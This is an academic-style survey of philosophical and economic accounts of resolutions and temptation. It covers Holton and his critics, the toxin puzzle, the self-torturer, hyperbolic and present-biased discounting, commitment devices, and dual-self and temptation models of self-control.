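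Liberman applies this to a person who has resolved not to eat donuts and now sees one:

1. Temptation makes it seem that there is a reason to eat the donut.
2. The only rational way to break a resolution is on purpose, so there seems to be a reason to intend to eat it.
3. Nobody can rationally intend both to eat it and not to eat it, so there seems to be a reason to give up the intention not to.
4. Giving up an intention rationally requires reconsidering it, so there seems to be a reason to reconsider.
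5. Reconsidering while intending not to would be a kind of akrasia, so there seems to be a reason to give up the second-order intention as well.
6. Giving up that intention rationally also requires reconsidering it, so there seems to be a reason to do that too.

The apparent reason is equally strong at every step, so the second intention comes under the same pressure as the first, and adding a third to protect the second would fail in the same way. Liberman thinks Holton needs something like the first four steps to explain why plain intentions give way. Holton also can't easily reject the fifth, because his account of judgement shift assumes that people see something wrong with acting against their intentions.

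Holton could appeal to willpower, which he regards as a skill or faculty that takes effort to use. But Liberman asks us to suppose that a person applies willpower of strength X to each intention, while the temptation against each has strength X + 10. Both intentions would then fail. There is no general reason to expect more willpower at the second level, since both intentions serve the same goal.

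A better reply is that people have a separate reason not to reconsider. Donuts are unhealthy, which is a reason not to eat them. People judge badly when standing over a box of donuts, which is a reason not to reopen the question there but has no bearing on whether donuts are worth eating. Liberman looks for a reason that generally supports the intention not to reconsider without equally supporting the original intention, and finds no strong candidate. But the reason that people judge badly under temptation appears among Holton's own rules, and it applies to most resolutions. If the intention not to reconsider has this extra support, it may survive pressure that would defeat the original intention.

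Each step is also an inference that a tempted person may not draw. Liberman argues only that the second intention is unreliable, and accepts that people with such resolutions sometimes resist temptation.

Her own proposal is that a resolution combines an intention with a *desire* not to reconsider it. People can rationally leave desires unsatisfied, as when someone who would love to be at the beach goes to work, so the fifth step no longer follows. The proposal also explains why some resolutions are stronger than others. A person who barely cares about keeping a resolution not to drink may give in to a bland lager, while one who cares a lot may turn down an excellent beer. The proposal's weakness is that the desire does not make reconsidering a mistake. If people can rationally reconsider while wanting not to, the desire is only one more motive, which may or may not be strong enough to stop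 them.

### Temptation as a source of reasons

In *Resolution and Resolve*, Bruxvoort (2023) argues that Liberman's objection also applies to Liberman's own view. A person's desire not to eat a donut may vanish when she sees fresh ones, and it is unclear why her desire to stick to her intention should last any longer. Liberman says the second desire has independent support, because people want to be effective agents who carry out their plans. Bruxvoort answers that effective agents don't keep every resolution, since a runner who follows a training plan too rigidly is likely to get injured or burn out. Bruxvoort adds that the wish to be effective may not matter much to a person in the moment of temptation.

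Bruxvoort's main objection, which also applies to Holton, is that having an intention doesn't by itself make it rational to disregard real reasons against it, because being rational partly consists in responding to reasons. For example, Bri has resolved to eat simple meals at home all weekend to save money. On Friday a friend invites her to join a group at her favourite restaurant, where she would have company, food she loves and no washing-up. These are real reasons to go, and temptation makes them vivid while she loses sight of her reasons for saving.

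Bruxvoort therefore rejects describing tempting desires as urges that push people around. On that description, a tempted person is like a swimmer in a current, who gets free only if the current is weak enough. People who think of their desires this way start predicting their actions when they should be deciding on them. For example, Vinny has resolved to work on Saturday, but hears that his friends are going to his favourite vineyard. He predicts that he will give in, so he accepts their invitation without asking what he should do.

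This describes Bri and Vinny well, but it doesn't fit every urge. Someone suppressing a laugh may see no reason to laugh. Bruxvoort's objection applies mainly to temptations that a person could defend in an argument.

Bruxvoort recommends becoming someone who is seldom tempted. A person who wants to love running might begin by playing dance music on each run, and then learn to notice the clear head and the pleasure of moving. This is sensible, but it takes a long time and Bri has to answer her friend tonight. Bruxvoort describes a resolute Bri who would respond much as Holton advises. She remembers that she made the resolution to resist invitations exactly like this one, discounts the invitation's attractions and declines to reconsider. Bruxvoort and Holton still disagree about what makes this possible. Bruxvoort thinks it depends on the person's desires and habits as a whole, and that a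 special intention is not enough.

### How the evening will look afterwards

Michael Bratman defends resolutions without requiring anyone to avoid reconsidering them. His example is Ann, who likes to read after dinner and loves fine beer, but can't concentrate on her book if she has more than one beer. Before dinner she prefers one beer and the book to several beers and no book. Each evening, after the first beer, she briefly prefers a second.

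Bratman points out that Ann is a planning agent, whose projects extend beyond the present moment, so it matters to her now how she will see her choice when the evening is over. If she can expect to be glad she stopped at one beer and to regret having a second, she has grounds to keep to her plan even though she now prefers to abandon it. She can fully reconsider the plan at the table and still rationally refuse the second beer.

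This is an advantage over Holton's account, but regret is an imperfect guide, because anticipated regret is only as trustworthy as the state of mind in which the person will feel it. Ann might drink the second beer and then persuade herself that the evening was well spent, since the discomfort that shifts people's judgement beforehand can also spare them regret afterwards. An anxious dieter, on the other hand, may regret every slice of birthday cake without having made a mistake.

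Bratman also has to explain why Ann should care now about her later attitude. Millgram describes how Bratman's answer developed in a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*. Bratman first defended plans as a way to save limited time and thought. That supports a general policy of not rethinking plans, but it doesn't explain why anyone should follow the policy when rethinking would clearly lead to a better choice, and following it anyway looks like "plan-worship". Bratman therefore added that people care about governing their own lives over time, and that keeping to plans is part of doing so.

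Millgram doubts that most people care much about self-governance, since they have children, take jobs under unpredictable bosses, and enjoy stories about characters swept away by passion. An officer who merely carries out orders also needs to plan consistently, and failing to do so seems to be the same mistake for him as for someone running her own life. Paul adds that many people also value spontaneity. These objections don't affect Ann's case if she cares about her evenings as a whole, but they count against treating self-governance as the reason everyone should keep to their plans.

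### The toxin puzzle

If we should stick to plans because they benefit us, it should sometimes be rational to carry out a plan whose benefits have already arrived. Kavka (1983) tests this idea with a thought experiment in *The Toxin Puzzle*. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account by morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep it.

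The offer pays you for intending to drink, whether or not you actually do. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking can only make you ill. If you realise at midnight that you will have no reason to drink, it is hard to see how you can sincerely intend to.

One response is that you can rationally intend to drink the toxin because drinking it would be rational. David Gauthier defends this by appeal to self-interest: a person who adopts and carries out the whole plan ends up richer than one who never adopts it. Others say that the intention is a promise to yourself. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that both defences fail. The promise defence is especially weak, because someone who can make herself a promise can presumably release herself from it. Gauthier is right that the plan is profitable, but by the afternoon you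 can keep all the money without drinking the toxin and getting ill.

Bratman's test gives different results for the toxin and the beer. If you drink the toxin, you will regret it that evening, whereas Ann will be glad that she stopped at one beer. So you have no grounds to follow through, and since you can foresee this at midnight, you can't rationally form the intention. You then miss out on a million dollars, strange as that sounds for a rational person, because the billionaire is paying for a state of mind, and a clear-headed person can't necessarily produce every state of mind that someone will pay for.

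Holton's rules give a less definite answer. You formed the resolution to overcome your reluctance to drink, which favours not reconsidering. But your only reason for forming it was the prize, and that reason is gone once the money has arrived, which favours reconsidering. Unlike the smoker's judgement, yours has not got worse in the meantime. This is a good reason to give the second consideration more weight, though the rules don't rank the two.

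### Failing without a single wrong choice

Tenenbaum (2023), in *Precis of Rational Powers in Action*, argues that there is often no moment of temptation at which a person chooses well or badly, although Holton and Bratman both look for one. Most goals are vague. Someone who sets out to bake a cake has not decided exactly how good it must be or when it must be ready. Suppose she stops to listen to the radio after whipping the eggs. One more second of listening will make no difference to the cake, and she would enjoy it, so she stays. The same is true a second later. But if she carries on like this, the eggs will collapse and there will be no cake.

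Tenenbaum thinks that each of her choices may be rational on its own, but that she has been irrational over the period as a whole. In his terms, an agent's rationality over an interval does not "supervene" on her rationality at each moment within it, which means that how rational she was at every moment does not settle how rational she was overall. Her goal permits her to get up at many points when she would prefer to go on listening. It requires her to do so at some of these points, but not at any particular one.

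A smoker who wants to quit soon is in a similar position, because she can always smoke this cigarette and still quit soon. Holton assumes that the smoker's preferences change when a cigarette is near, a pattern that economists describe with discount curves. But the baker fails even though her preferences never change.

The hardest version of this problem is the self-torturer, which the philosopher Warren Quinn described in 1990. A person agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through her body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000 (agony). Once a week she may move the dial up by one setting, but she can never move it down. Each step is so small that she can barely feel the difference, if at all. In Quinn's version she receives $10,000 a step, or $10 million in total if she reaches the top. Tenenbaum raises the payment to $100,000 a step, for a total of $100 million.

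She prefers setting 1 to setting 0, because she gets $100,000 for no noticeable pain. She prefers 2 to 1 for the same reason, and so on up to 1,000. If she takes the option she prefers at each step, she ends up at 1,000, where she would gladly return all the money to be back at 0. Her preferences are therefore circular, and none of the settings is best by her own standards.

Quinn advised the self-torturer to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though going one step further will look better when she gets there. Her problem is then how to keep a resolution. Decision theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice, implies instead that there is a last setting at which stopping is permissible. If that setting is 400, moving to 401 would be irrational.

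Tenenbaum finds this implausible because it implies that accepting a single offer could be irrational. Suppose someone's bad back already hurts as much as the self-torturer does at setting 400. A company makes her a one-time offer of $100,000 to test a cosmetic that will raise her pain to the level of setting 401. She can't tell the two levels apart, and she wants the money for a new kitchen. It would be odd to call her irrational for accepting, yet she is making the same trade as the self-torturer who moves from 400 to 401. On Tenenbaum's view, the difference is that the self-torturer's choice, unlike the single offer, belongs to a series that threatens the self-torturer's goal of a fairly painless life.

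A decision theorist could reply that the comparison is unfair because the self-torturer has $40 million by setting 400, so another $100,000 means much less to her than to someone saving for a kitchen. The cases match only if the woman with the bad back is equally rich. She would then have less reason to accept the offer, but accepting would still hardly seem irrational, and Tenenbaum's argument requires no more than that.

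In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore accepts that moving up always satisfies her preferences better than staying put, but argues that at some settings it is still not what she ought to do, because it fails a further necessary condition. Portmore and Tenenbaum therefore agree that she may sometimes turn down the option she prefers, but disagree about whether she must do so at any particular setting.

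### Steadfast or stubborn

For Holton, a steadfast person keeps a resolution when the rules favour not reconsidering it, and a stubborn person keeps it when they favour reconsidering. Cohen and Handfield object that the rules often favour both. A patient arriving for a painful operation might discover that she fears pain more than she had realised. This is an important new circumstance, so the rules allow her to reconsider. But her judgement is also worse at the clinic door than it was at home, so they allow her to refuse to reconsider. Either way, she acts on a habit that is rational to have, which makes it too easy to be rational. More detailed rules would help only up to a point, because fully detailed ones would amount to "do whatever benefits you", and habits would no longer matter.

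Holton accepts that his rules conflict, and thinks this reflects a real difficulty in deciding when to reconsider. He advises people who are prone to self-deception to lean toward not reconsidering. This advice is useful to people who know they are prone to it, but many don't know. Cohen and Handfield suggest that some resolve is part of being an agent, since a person who never stops deliberating will never finish anything. Their argument explains why everyone needs some resolve, but doesn't establish how much they need.

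Bratman's regret test can lead to a different answer from Holton's standard. Consider again the person who resolved to go without water for two days out of curiosity. By Holton's standard, she is stubborn if she continues once the thirst becomes terrible. But if she would be proud afterwards that she held out, and annoyed with herself if she had stopped, the regret test favours continuing. Holton's verdict seems better here, because people can be proud of finishing something that was never worth doing.

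Tenenbaum holds that the value of a strict rule depends on the goal it serves. A novelist who could take any single day off may end up taking every day off, so she might commit to writing 2,000 words a week, or to staying at home every Wednesday from nine to seven. The stricter the policy, the less likely she is to neglect the book, but the more it will interfere with other things she cares about. If the novel were nearly finished, she would be stubborn to miss her sister's wedding because it fell on a Wednesday.

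Giving up can be a failing even when it involves no inconsistency. Tenenbaum imagines two cowards looking for the Holy Grail who learn that a murderous rabbit guards the way. Sticker keeps the goal but never gets past the rabbit, so he is obviously irrational because he fails to take the means to his own end. Shifter decides that she never needed the Grail and goes home. She abandons any goal that turns out to be dangerous, so her actions always match her current aims. Tenenbaum still counts her cowardice as a defect of rationality, because it prevents her from achieving any goal that takes courage.

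## Mathematical models in which preferences reverse as a reward comes near

A smoker who resolved on Sunday to refuse cigarettes changes her mind on Friday night. The main difference is that a cigarette is now within reach; she has learned nothing new about smoking. Economists and psychologists model this change through discounting, which means giving a reward less weight the longer one has to wait for it. Some forms of discounting produce a preference reversal, in which a person switches from a larger, later reward to a smaller, sooner one as the sooner one comes near.

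### Why a constant rate never reverses a preference

Economists traditionally assume exponential discounting. On this assumption, a reward of size A that arrives after D days has the present value

V = A × δ^D

where the discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1. Each extra day of waiting removes the same proportion of whatever value is left.

Suppose an agent can have 50, or can have 100 a day and a half later. When the smaller reward is x days away, the two values are 50 × δ^x and 100 × δ^(x + 1.5). Their ratio is 1 to 2δ^1.5 however far off the rewards are, because δ^x cancels out. A very impatient agent, with a low δ, takes the 50, but she would also have chosen it a year in advance.

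Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that discounting at a constant rate is the only kind of discounting that keeps plans stable. He considered someone who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time and can revise the plan at any moment. He assumed that the weight this person gives a future date depends on how far away it is. A date such as a birthday might also deserve extra weight for its own sake, but that extra weight doesn't change as the date approaches. As time passes, every future date gets closer and gains weight. The person keeps to the plan only if all the weights grow in the same proportion, which requires a constant discount rate. Strotz supposed that most people are born overvaluing what is near, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate.

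### The hyperbolic curve

Ainslie (2006), in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, reports that the choices of people and animals fit a hyperbola better than an exponential curve. Its formula is

V = A/(1 + kD)

where k measures impatience. With k = 1 per day, which is very impatient but keeps the arithmetic simple, the two rewards have these values:

| Days until the smaller reward | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 |
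|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 28.6 |
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 40.0 |

The agent prefers the larger reward until the smaller one is half a day away, then her preference reverses. The extra wait for the larger reward is always a day and a half, but it matters more as the smaller reward gets closer. Five days before the smaller reward, the extra wait raises the denominator from 6 to 7.5, which has little effect. When the smaller reward is available immediately, it raises the denominator from 1 to 2.5, more than doubling it.

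People's answers to questions about money show the same falling rate. Laibson (2010), in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, works through figures from a 1981 study by the economist Richard Thaler. Someone who thinks $15 today is as good as $20 in a month discounts at 345% a year, while someone who thinks it is as good as $100 in ten years discounts at only 19% a year.

Ainslie particularly emphasizes the animal experiments because people often give the answer they think is rational or the one they think the experimenter wants. Animals have no theories about either, and they also switch to the smaller reward as it becomes imminent.

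### Deciding a whole series at once

Suppose the choice between 50 and 100 comes up every five days, and the agent has to settle several of these choices together at the moment when the first 50 is available. Ainslie calls this bundling. If she adds up the discounted values, she gets these totals:

| Choices decided together | Always taking the 50 | Always waiting for the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
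| 2 | 58.3 | 53.3 |
| 3 | 62.9 | 61.3 |
| 4 | 66.0 | 67.0 |

With three choices, the smaller rewards are still worth more in total, but with four she does better by waiting every time. Only the first 50 is close enough to be tempting. In each later pair the 100 is worth more, and with enough pairs these differences add up to outweigh the temptation. Bundling would make no difference to an exponential discounter, because the ratio between the two rewards' discounted values is the same in every pair.

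Ainslie cites experiments that found this effect. Kirby and Guastello (2001) offered students a choice, in each of five weeks, between a smaller sum immediately and a larger one a week later. Students who decided for all five weeks at once chose the larger sums substantially more often than those who decided week by week, and the effect was greater when the rewards were pizza. Rats also waited more often when one choice applied to three trials.

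In these experiments, the experimenter tied the choices together. A dieter has to do this herself, and Ainslie thinks she does it by treating today's choice as a precedent. If she sees herself take the cake today, she expects less of her diet, so she has less to gain by refusing cake next time. In the example with four choices, the agent loses 10 by waiting today, since she gives up 50 for something worth 40. Waiting on the three later occasions would gain her about 11. If taking the 50 today means she will also take it on those occasions, she gains 10 but loses about 11.

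Ainslie illustrated this at a conference by asking the audience to imagine a game. Each person in turn says "defect" and receives a euro, or says "cooperate" and earns ten cents for everyone in the room. Each person plays only once, so nobody can be punished for defecting. But each move affects what later players expect, and so whether they think cooperating is worthwhile. In a related experiment with two-person games, Monterosso and colleagues (2002) gave players false reports of their partners' moves, and found that reported defections reduced cooperation more lastingly than reported cooperation increased it.

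An obvious objection is that the agent need not treat today's choice as a sign of later ones. Eating cake today doesn't change what cake will be worth in five days. If a lapse only reveals a weakness she already had, refusing the cake keeps her from discovering the weakness but doesn't remove it. She could also decide that today is an exception, eat the cake, and start waiting next time.

Ainslie answers that her prediction of her own conduct affects that conduct. A lapse lowers her expectations, which makes the next lapse more likely, so a lapse helps cause later ones as well as being a sign of them. He supports this with a thought experiment he devised with John Monterosso. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. She then has no reason to refuse today's cigarette. If the angel instead tells her that she will never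 smoke again after today, one more cigarette seems harmless. Refusing seems worth the effort only while she is unsure whether she will keep smoking.

This answer explains how a precedent can matter, but it doesn't show that anyone must accept one. In the example with four choices, waiting today is better for the agent only if a lapse would raise the chance of taking the later 50s by more than about 90 percentage points. With ten choices, the figure falls to about 51. The agent therefore needs either a long series or a very strong belief in the precedent. Ainslie himself notes that people set their diets aside at Thanksgiving without much damage. Consistent with this, Kirby and Guastello found that students choosing week by week showed an intermediate degree of self-control when the researchers only suggested that the current choice might indicate later ones.

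Relying on precedents also has drawbacks. Someone who treats every meal as a test of her character may become rigid about food, and Ainslie links extreme cases to compulsive disorders.

Ainslie thinks self-prediction may also explain why some urges come on suddenly. Diners who always order dessert, and those who never do, have little reason to waver when a dessert trolley arrives. A diner who has only weakly decided against dessert feels some appetite. This makes the dessert more attractive and giving in more likely, which increases the appetite further. Ainslie proposes this as a likely mechanism, but there is little direct evidence for it.

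### Present bias and procrastination

Economists often replace the hyperbola with a simpler formula. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, trace it to a 1968 model of how one generation weighs the welfare of the next. An agent values a stream of pleasures and pains as

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where u₀ is what she feels now, u₁ is what she will feel in the next period, and so on. The number δ is the ordinary discount factor. The number β reduces the weight of the whole future relative to the present, and an agent whose β is below 1 has present bias.

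Suppose an agent with β = ½ and δ = 1 has a task whose effort is worth −6 to her on the day she does it and whose benefit is worth 8 the next day. Doing the task today is worth −6 + ½ × 8 = −2. Doing it tomorrow is worth ½ × (−6 + 8) = 1, because both the effort and the benefit are then in the future. She therefore plans to do it tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, the same calculation leads her to put it off again, and she may never do it.

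*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) distinguishes naive agents, who believe they will carry out such plans, from sophisticated agents, who foresee that they won't. Here the sophisticated agent also values doing the task today at −2, so foresight alone doesn't lead the agent to do it. Foresight matters more when there is a deadline.

In one of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays, and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. An agent without present bias writes the report in the first week and misses the worst film. A naive agent with a β of one half compares a loss of 3 now with half of 5, and waits. She reasons the same way in the second and third weeks, and ends up missing the best film. A sophisticated agent knows that if she hasn't written the report by the third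 week, she will put it off until the fourth. In the second week she compares a loss of 5 now with half of 13, and writes it. She foresees this in the first week, so she waits, because half of 5 is less than 3.

Foresight is harmful if the agent instead has a coupon for just one of the four films. Without present bias, she would wait for the best. The naive agent intends to wait too, but uses her coupon in the third week, when 8 now beats half of 13. The sophisticated agent foresees that she would do the same, so in the second week she would be choosing between 5 now and half of 8, and would take the 5. She foresees this too, so in the first week she is choosing between 3 now and half of 5, and she uses her coupon on the worst film. Although her reasoning is correct at each step, she gets 3, when wrongly believing that she would wait for the best film would have got her 8.

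Sophisticated agents can also act too early. For example, someone can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. Saturday would be best, but she knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday, so she writes a worse paper on Friday.

Most people are probably somewhere between the two extremes. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) cites an experiment by Fedyk that estimated the participants' β at 0.82. The participants put other people's β at 0.87, which is close to that estimate, but their own at 1.03, which means no present bias.

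### Ulysses and the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He expects to change his mind when he hears it, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. This is precommitment, which means removing an option in advance so that he cannot act on a later urge. The smoker's resolution leaves the cigarette within reach, so whether she smokes still depends on her state of mind at the party.

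Strotz opens his paper with Ulysses' orders to the crew. He describes two strategies for people who foresee their own reversals, precommitment and "consistent planning", which means choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. The sophisticated filmgoer plans consistently when she uses her coupon in the first week, a result she might prefer to avoid by binding herself. Strotz mentions that he had his own salary paid over twelve months rather than nine, although he could have used the interest.

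An agent can also leave an option open but attach a penalty to it. Suppose the sophisticated agent faces the task that costs 6 and brings 8, and arranges today to pay an immediate fine of 3 tomorrow if she hasn't done it. Tomorrow she will value doing the task at −2 and paying the fine at −3, so she will do the task. She accepts the arrangement today because it secures a plan she values at 1, and she expects never to pay the fine. Laibson's example is a researcher who promises three colleagues $1,000 each if a draft isn't finished by Friday night. A naive agent sees no point in such a promise because she believes she will finish anyway.

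An exponential discounter has no reason to give up options in this way, so a willingness to do so is evidence that preferences reverse. Ainslie cites experiments in which animals sometimes chose, in advance, an option that kept the smaller, sooner reward from becoming available. The economist Alfred Marshall noticed that the poor often bought coal or alcohol in small amounts instead of keeping a cheaper stock at home. Ainslie's *"Eyes Open" Self Control* describes this as paying to forestall their own impulses. Researchers have since tested commitment devices in field trials.

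### What commitment devices can guarantee

In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) study how much harm present bias can do in tasks of any length. They represent a task as a network of stages joined by one-way links that never loop back. Each link is an action with a cost. At every stage, the agent multiplies the cost of the next action by a number b, greater than 1, and counts later costs at face value. Setting b to 2 is equivalent to a β of one half.

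A sophisticated agent never spends more than b times the effort that the easiest route requires. A naive agent can spend far more, because the worst case grows exponentially with the number of stages. Underestimating one's bias even slightly can be as harmful as ignoring it altogether. Overestimating it is much safer in the worst case, because the agent spends at most the effort of the easiest route times the bias she believes she has.

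Sophisticated agents can respond strangely to incentives. Suppose b is 2 and a project's first stage costs 3. The agent can then finish immediately for 3, or wait at no cost and pay 5 later. She gets a reward only if she finishes.

- If the reward is 9, she would abandon the project after a delay, because the final 5 would feel like 10. She therefore knows she will finish without delay. Starting feels like 2 × 3 + 3 = 9, so she starts.
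- If the reward is 10, she would no longer abandon the project after a delay, so she knows that she will delay. Starting now feels like 2 × 3 + 5 = 11, so she refuses.

Increasing the reward has made the project less attractive by making procrastination possible.

When the links carry rewards instead of costs, the naive agent does better in the worst case than the sophisticated one. The naive agent always collects at least 1/b of the best possible total, but the sophisticated agent may collect an exponentially small share. For example, the sophisticated agent with the film coupon takes the 3 because each film is worth less than twice the one before. She would still go in the first week if the series continued in this way for another twenty weeks.

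Kleinberg and colleagues examine three commitment devices, each of which would get the filmgoer to the best film:

- **Paying now to increase a later reward.** She could prepay for a dinner after the last film, which raises its value from 13 to 17. In the third week, half of 17 would beat 8, so she would wait, and she would also wait in the earlier weeks. In other tasks, however, this device can still leave the agent with an exponentially small share.
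- **Adding a shortcut past the temptations.** A friend could offer to keep the coupon until the last Saturday. In a task with n stages, adding shortcuts of this kind can always secure at least 1/(bn) of the best total.
- **Deleting options.** The cinema could refuse coupons on the third Saturday. In a task with more than b stages, and for any number k above 2, deleting at most a fraction 2/k of the links can secure at least 1/n^k of the best total.

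For very long tasks, the last two guarantees are much better than an exponentially small share, but they are still small. If a task has 100 stages and b is 2, shortcuts guarantee 1/200 of the best total, and deleting up to half of the links (k = 4) guarantees only one part in a hundred million. These figures are for the worst possible task, and many tasks will go far better. In the proof for deletions, the choice of which links to remove depends on the best route and the size of every reward, so whoever imposes the restrictions has to know the whole task in advance.

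### When it is better to keep options open

Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people don't bind themselves to their plans more often. His answer was that people can seldom predict their future tastes and opportunities well, so they have a reason to give something up to keep their options open.

Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, puts numbers on this trade-off. An agent has an hour-long task, such as joining a retirement plan, and loses $5 for every day she leaves it undone. The cost of the hour varies from day to day between $0 and $40. Her β is 0.7, and she knows it. She can bind herself, free of charge, to do the task on the first day, but she prefers not to, because that day might be a costly one. She would rather wait for a cheaper day, though she knows she will probably wait too long. Binding would appeal to her more if the cost of the hour varied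 less, and would appeal to her less if she underestimated her bias or had to pay a few dollars for the contract.

In Laibson's model the agent still has present bias, but some steep discounting may be a rational response to risk. Suppose a company promises a reward but may collapse, at a constant rate of h per day. The chance that the company survives D days is e^(−hD), so an agent who knows h discounts exponentially. If she doesn't know h, she has to average over the possible rates. Suppose she thinks low rates are more likely than high ones, with probabilities that follow an exponential distribution with mean k. The average chance of survival is then exactly 1/(1 + kD), the hyperbolic formula. An agent who has no impatience, and only doubts that she will receive the reward, can therefore discount hyperbolically.

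If k is 1, she prefers 50 now to 100 in a day and a half, but prefers the 100 if both rewards are five days further off. She won't change her mind if she waits out the five days, although her choices look like a preference reversal. If the company is still in business by then, she has learned that it is more reliable than she feared. Her k has fallen to 1/6, so the 100 is worth 80 to her and she still prefers it. Ericson and Laibson point out more generally that choices can differ between dates even though the underlying preferences are consistent. They prefer "present-focused" to "present-biased" because "bias" implies a mistake. An agent of this kind gains nothing by binding herself to wait, and if she hears that the company is in trouble, she will want to be free to take the 50.

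Doubt about payment may explain part of the results of experiments with money, and Laibson lists it among the problems with such studies. It explains some other results poorly. In a 2007 experiment by McClure and colleagues, 60% of very thirsty volunteers chose juice immediately over twice as much in five minutes, but only 30% chose the smaller amount when the delays were 20 and 25 minutes. A volunteer who simply wanted as much juice as possible would take the immediate juice out of doubt alone only if they thought the experimenters would probably fail to deliver the larger amount within five minutes.

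Both explanations can be true of the same person, but they favour different remedies. A person has a reason to bind herself if she expects to switch without learning anything new, and a reason not to if she expects new information to change her mind. Ulysses had unusually good reason to have himself tied to the mast, because he knew what the song would do to him and that the danger would end once the ship had passed. Laibson's agent doesn't know on which day the task will be unusually burdensome, so a contract strict enough to stop her procrastinating would also hold her to the task on a day when she had good reason to wait.

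## Mathematical models in which resisting temptation has a cost

Economists have models in which an urge and a goal compete at the same moment, and resisting the urge has a cost. These models describe someone who eats a salad while craving the burger on the same menu. She never changes her mind about what to eat, but lunch would have been easier without the burger there. She doesn't fit the discounting models, in which a person has a single ranking of her options at any moment and the ranking changes as a reward comes near.

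### The planner and the doer

Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, wanted to explain why people joined Christmas clubs, savings schemes that for many years paid no interest. Strotz had already explained why people who expect their preferences to change might bind themselves, but Shefrin and Thaler thought his explanation left out whether people regard their later preferences as mistaken. Suppose a man shopping at three in the afternoon prefers fish but will prefer meat at dinner time. The mere fact that his preference will change gives him no reason to buy fish. But a man who always orders too much in restaurants has a good reason to phone in his order at three, because he regards his hungry judgement as the mistaken one.

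Their model therefore contains a "planner" and a series of "doers", one for each period. Each doer controls spending in its period and cares only about pleasure in that period. If unrestrained, the first doer would borrow against all the person's future income and spend everything at once. The planner cares about the pleasures of all the doers but spends nothing directly.

The planner can restrain a doer by imposing a rule, such as a ban on borrowing, or by changing what the doer enjoys, for example through guilt. Guilt makes each extra dollar of spending less pleasant, so the doer stops sooner, but it also reduces the pleasure of what the doer does spend. The planner adds guilt until the loss to today's doer equals the gain to later ones. A pension that locks money away limits spending without guilt, which is why precommitment can be worth its inflexibility.

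Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to a bank owner who makes an employee approve loans based on a fixed credit score. Interviews might be more accurate, but the owner can't be sure that the employee will conduct them in the bank's interest. Personal rules may similarly explain why many students turned down subsidised loans at 3% interest, even though they could have made a guaranteed profit by putting the money in a savings account. A rule against borrowing costs them that profit but protects them from spending the loan.

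### The value of a menu

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, model the same conflict with a single person whose preferences never change. In the morning she chooses a menu, and at lunchtime she chooses a meal from it. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y each range over everything on the menu. The number u(x) is how good she considers x when it is the only option, and v(x) is how tempting it is. At lunch she picks the meal with the highest u + v. Her cost of self-control is the gap between the v of the most tempting item and the v of what she eats.

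Suppose the two meals have these values:

| | u | v | u + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Burger | 6 | 3 | 9 |

A menu with only salad is worth 10, and a menu with only the burger is worth 9 − 3 = 6. If both are available, she eats the salad, but the menu is worth only 10 − 3 = 7. In the morning she would therefore pay up to 3 to have the burger removed, even though she isn't going to eat it.

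If v(burger) rises to 5, the burger's total is 11 and she gives in. The full menu is then worth 11 − 5 = 6. Her cost of self-control falls to zero because she eats the most tempting item, but she gets a meal she considers worse by 4. Removing the burger is never worth more than 4 to her, however tempting it becomes.

Gul and Pesendorfer's main assumption is *set-betweenness*. If a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, she ranks the menu that combines them no higher than A and no lower than B. In the example, the combined menu is worth 7, which lies between 10 and 6. Someone without temptations would value it at 10, since she could ignore the burger. Gul and Pesendorfer proved that a u and a v of this kind exist for anyone whose ranking of menus satisfies set-betweenness and three other, more familiar axioms. One of these is independence, which implies that if two menus are each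 mixed with the same chance of a third, her preference between them doesn't change.

*Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) points out that set-betweenness rules out some plausible kinds of temptation. Suppose a dieter doesn't know whether she will crave crisps or cake. If the menu offers broccoli and only one of these, she may be lucky and crave the other. A menu with all three exposes her to temptation either way, so she may like it less than both of the shorter menus. Set-betweenness forbids this, because it requires that combining two menus never produces one she likes less than both. The axiom suits a person who can predict what will tempt her.

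### When attention is already loaded

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, return to a model with two selves, but theirs agree about how pleasant the present is. A patient long-run self cares about all periods, while each period has its own short-run self, who cares only about that period. In every period, the long-run self first chooses how much to alter the short-run self's preferences, at some cost to both, and then the short-run self acts. Fudenberg and Levine show that the model is mathematically equivalent to one person making the best plan she can, given the cost of self-control.

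The short-run self doesn't care about choices that affect only the future, so the long-run self can control those choices with almost no effort. A person at a bank can therefore sensibly limit how much cash she withdraws for the evening. The model implies that she will spend all of a small cash windfall, but less of the same sum if it arrives in her bank account.

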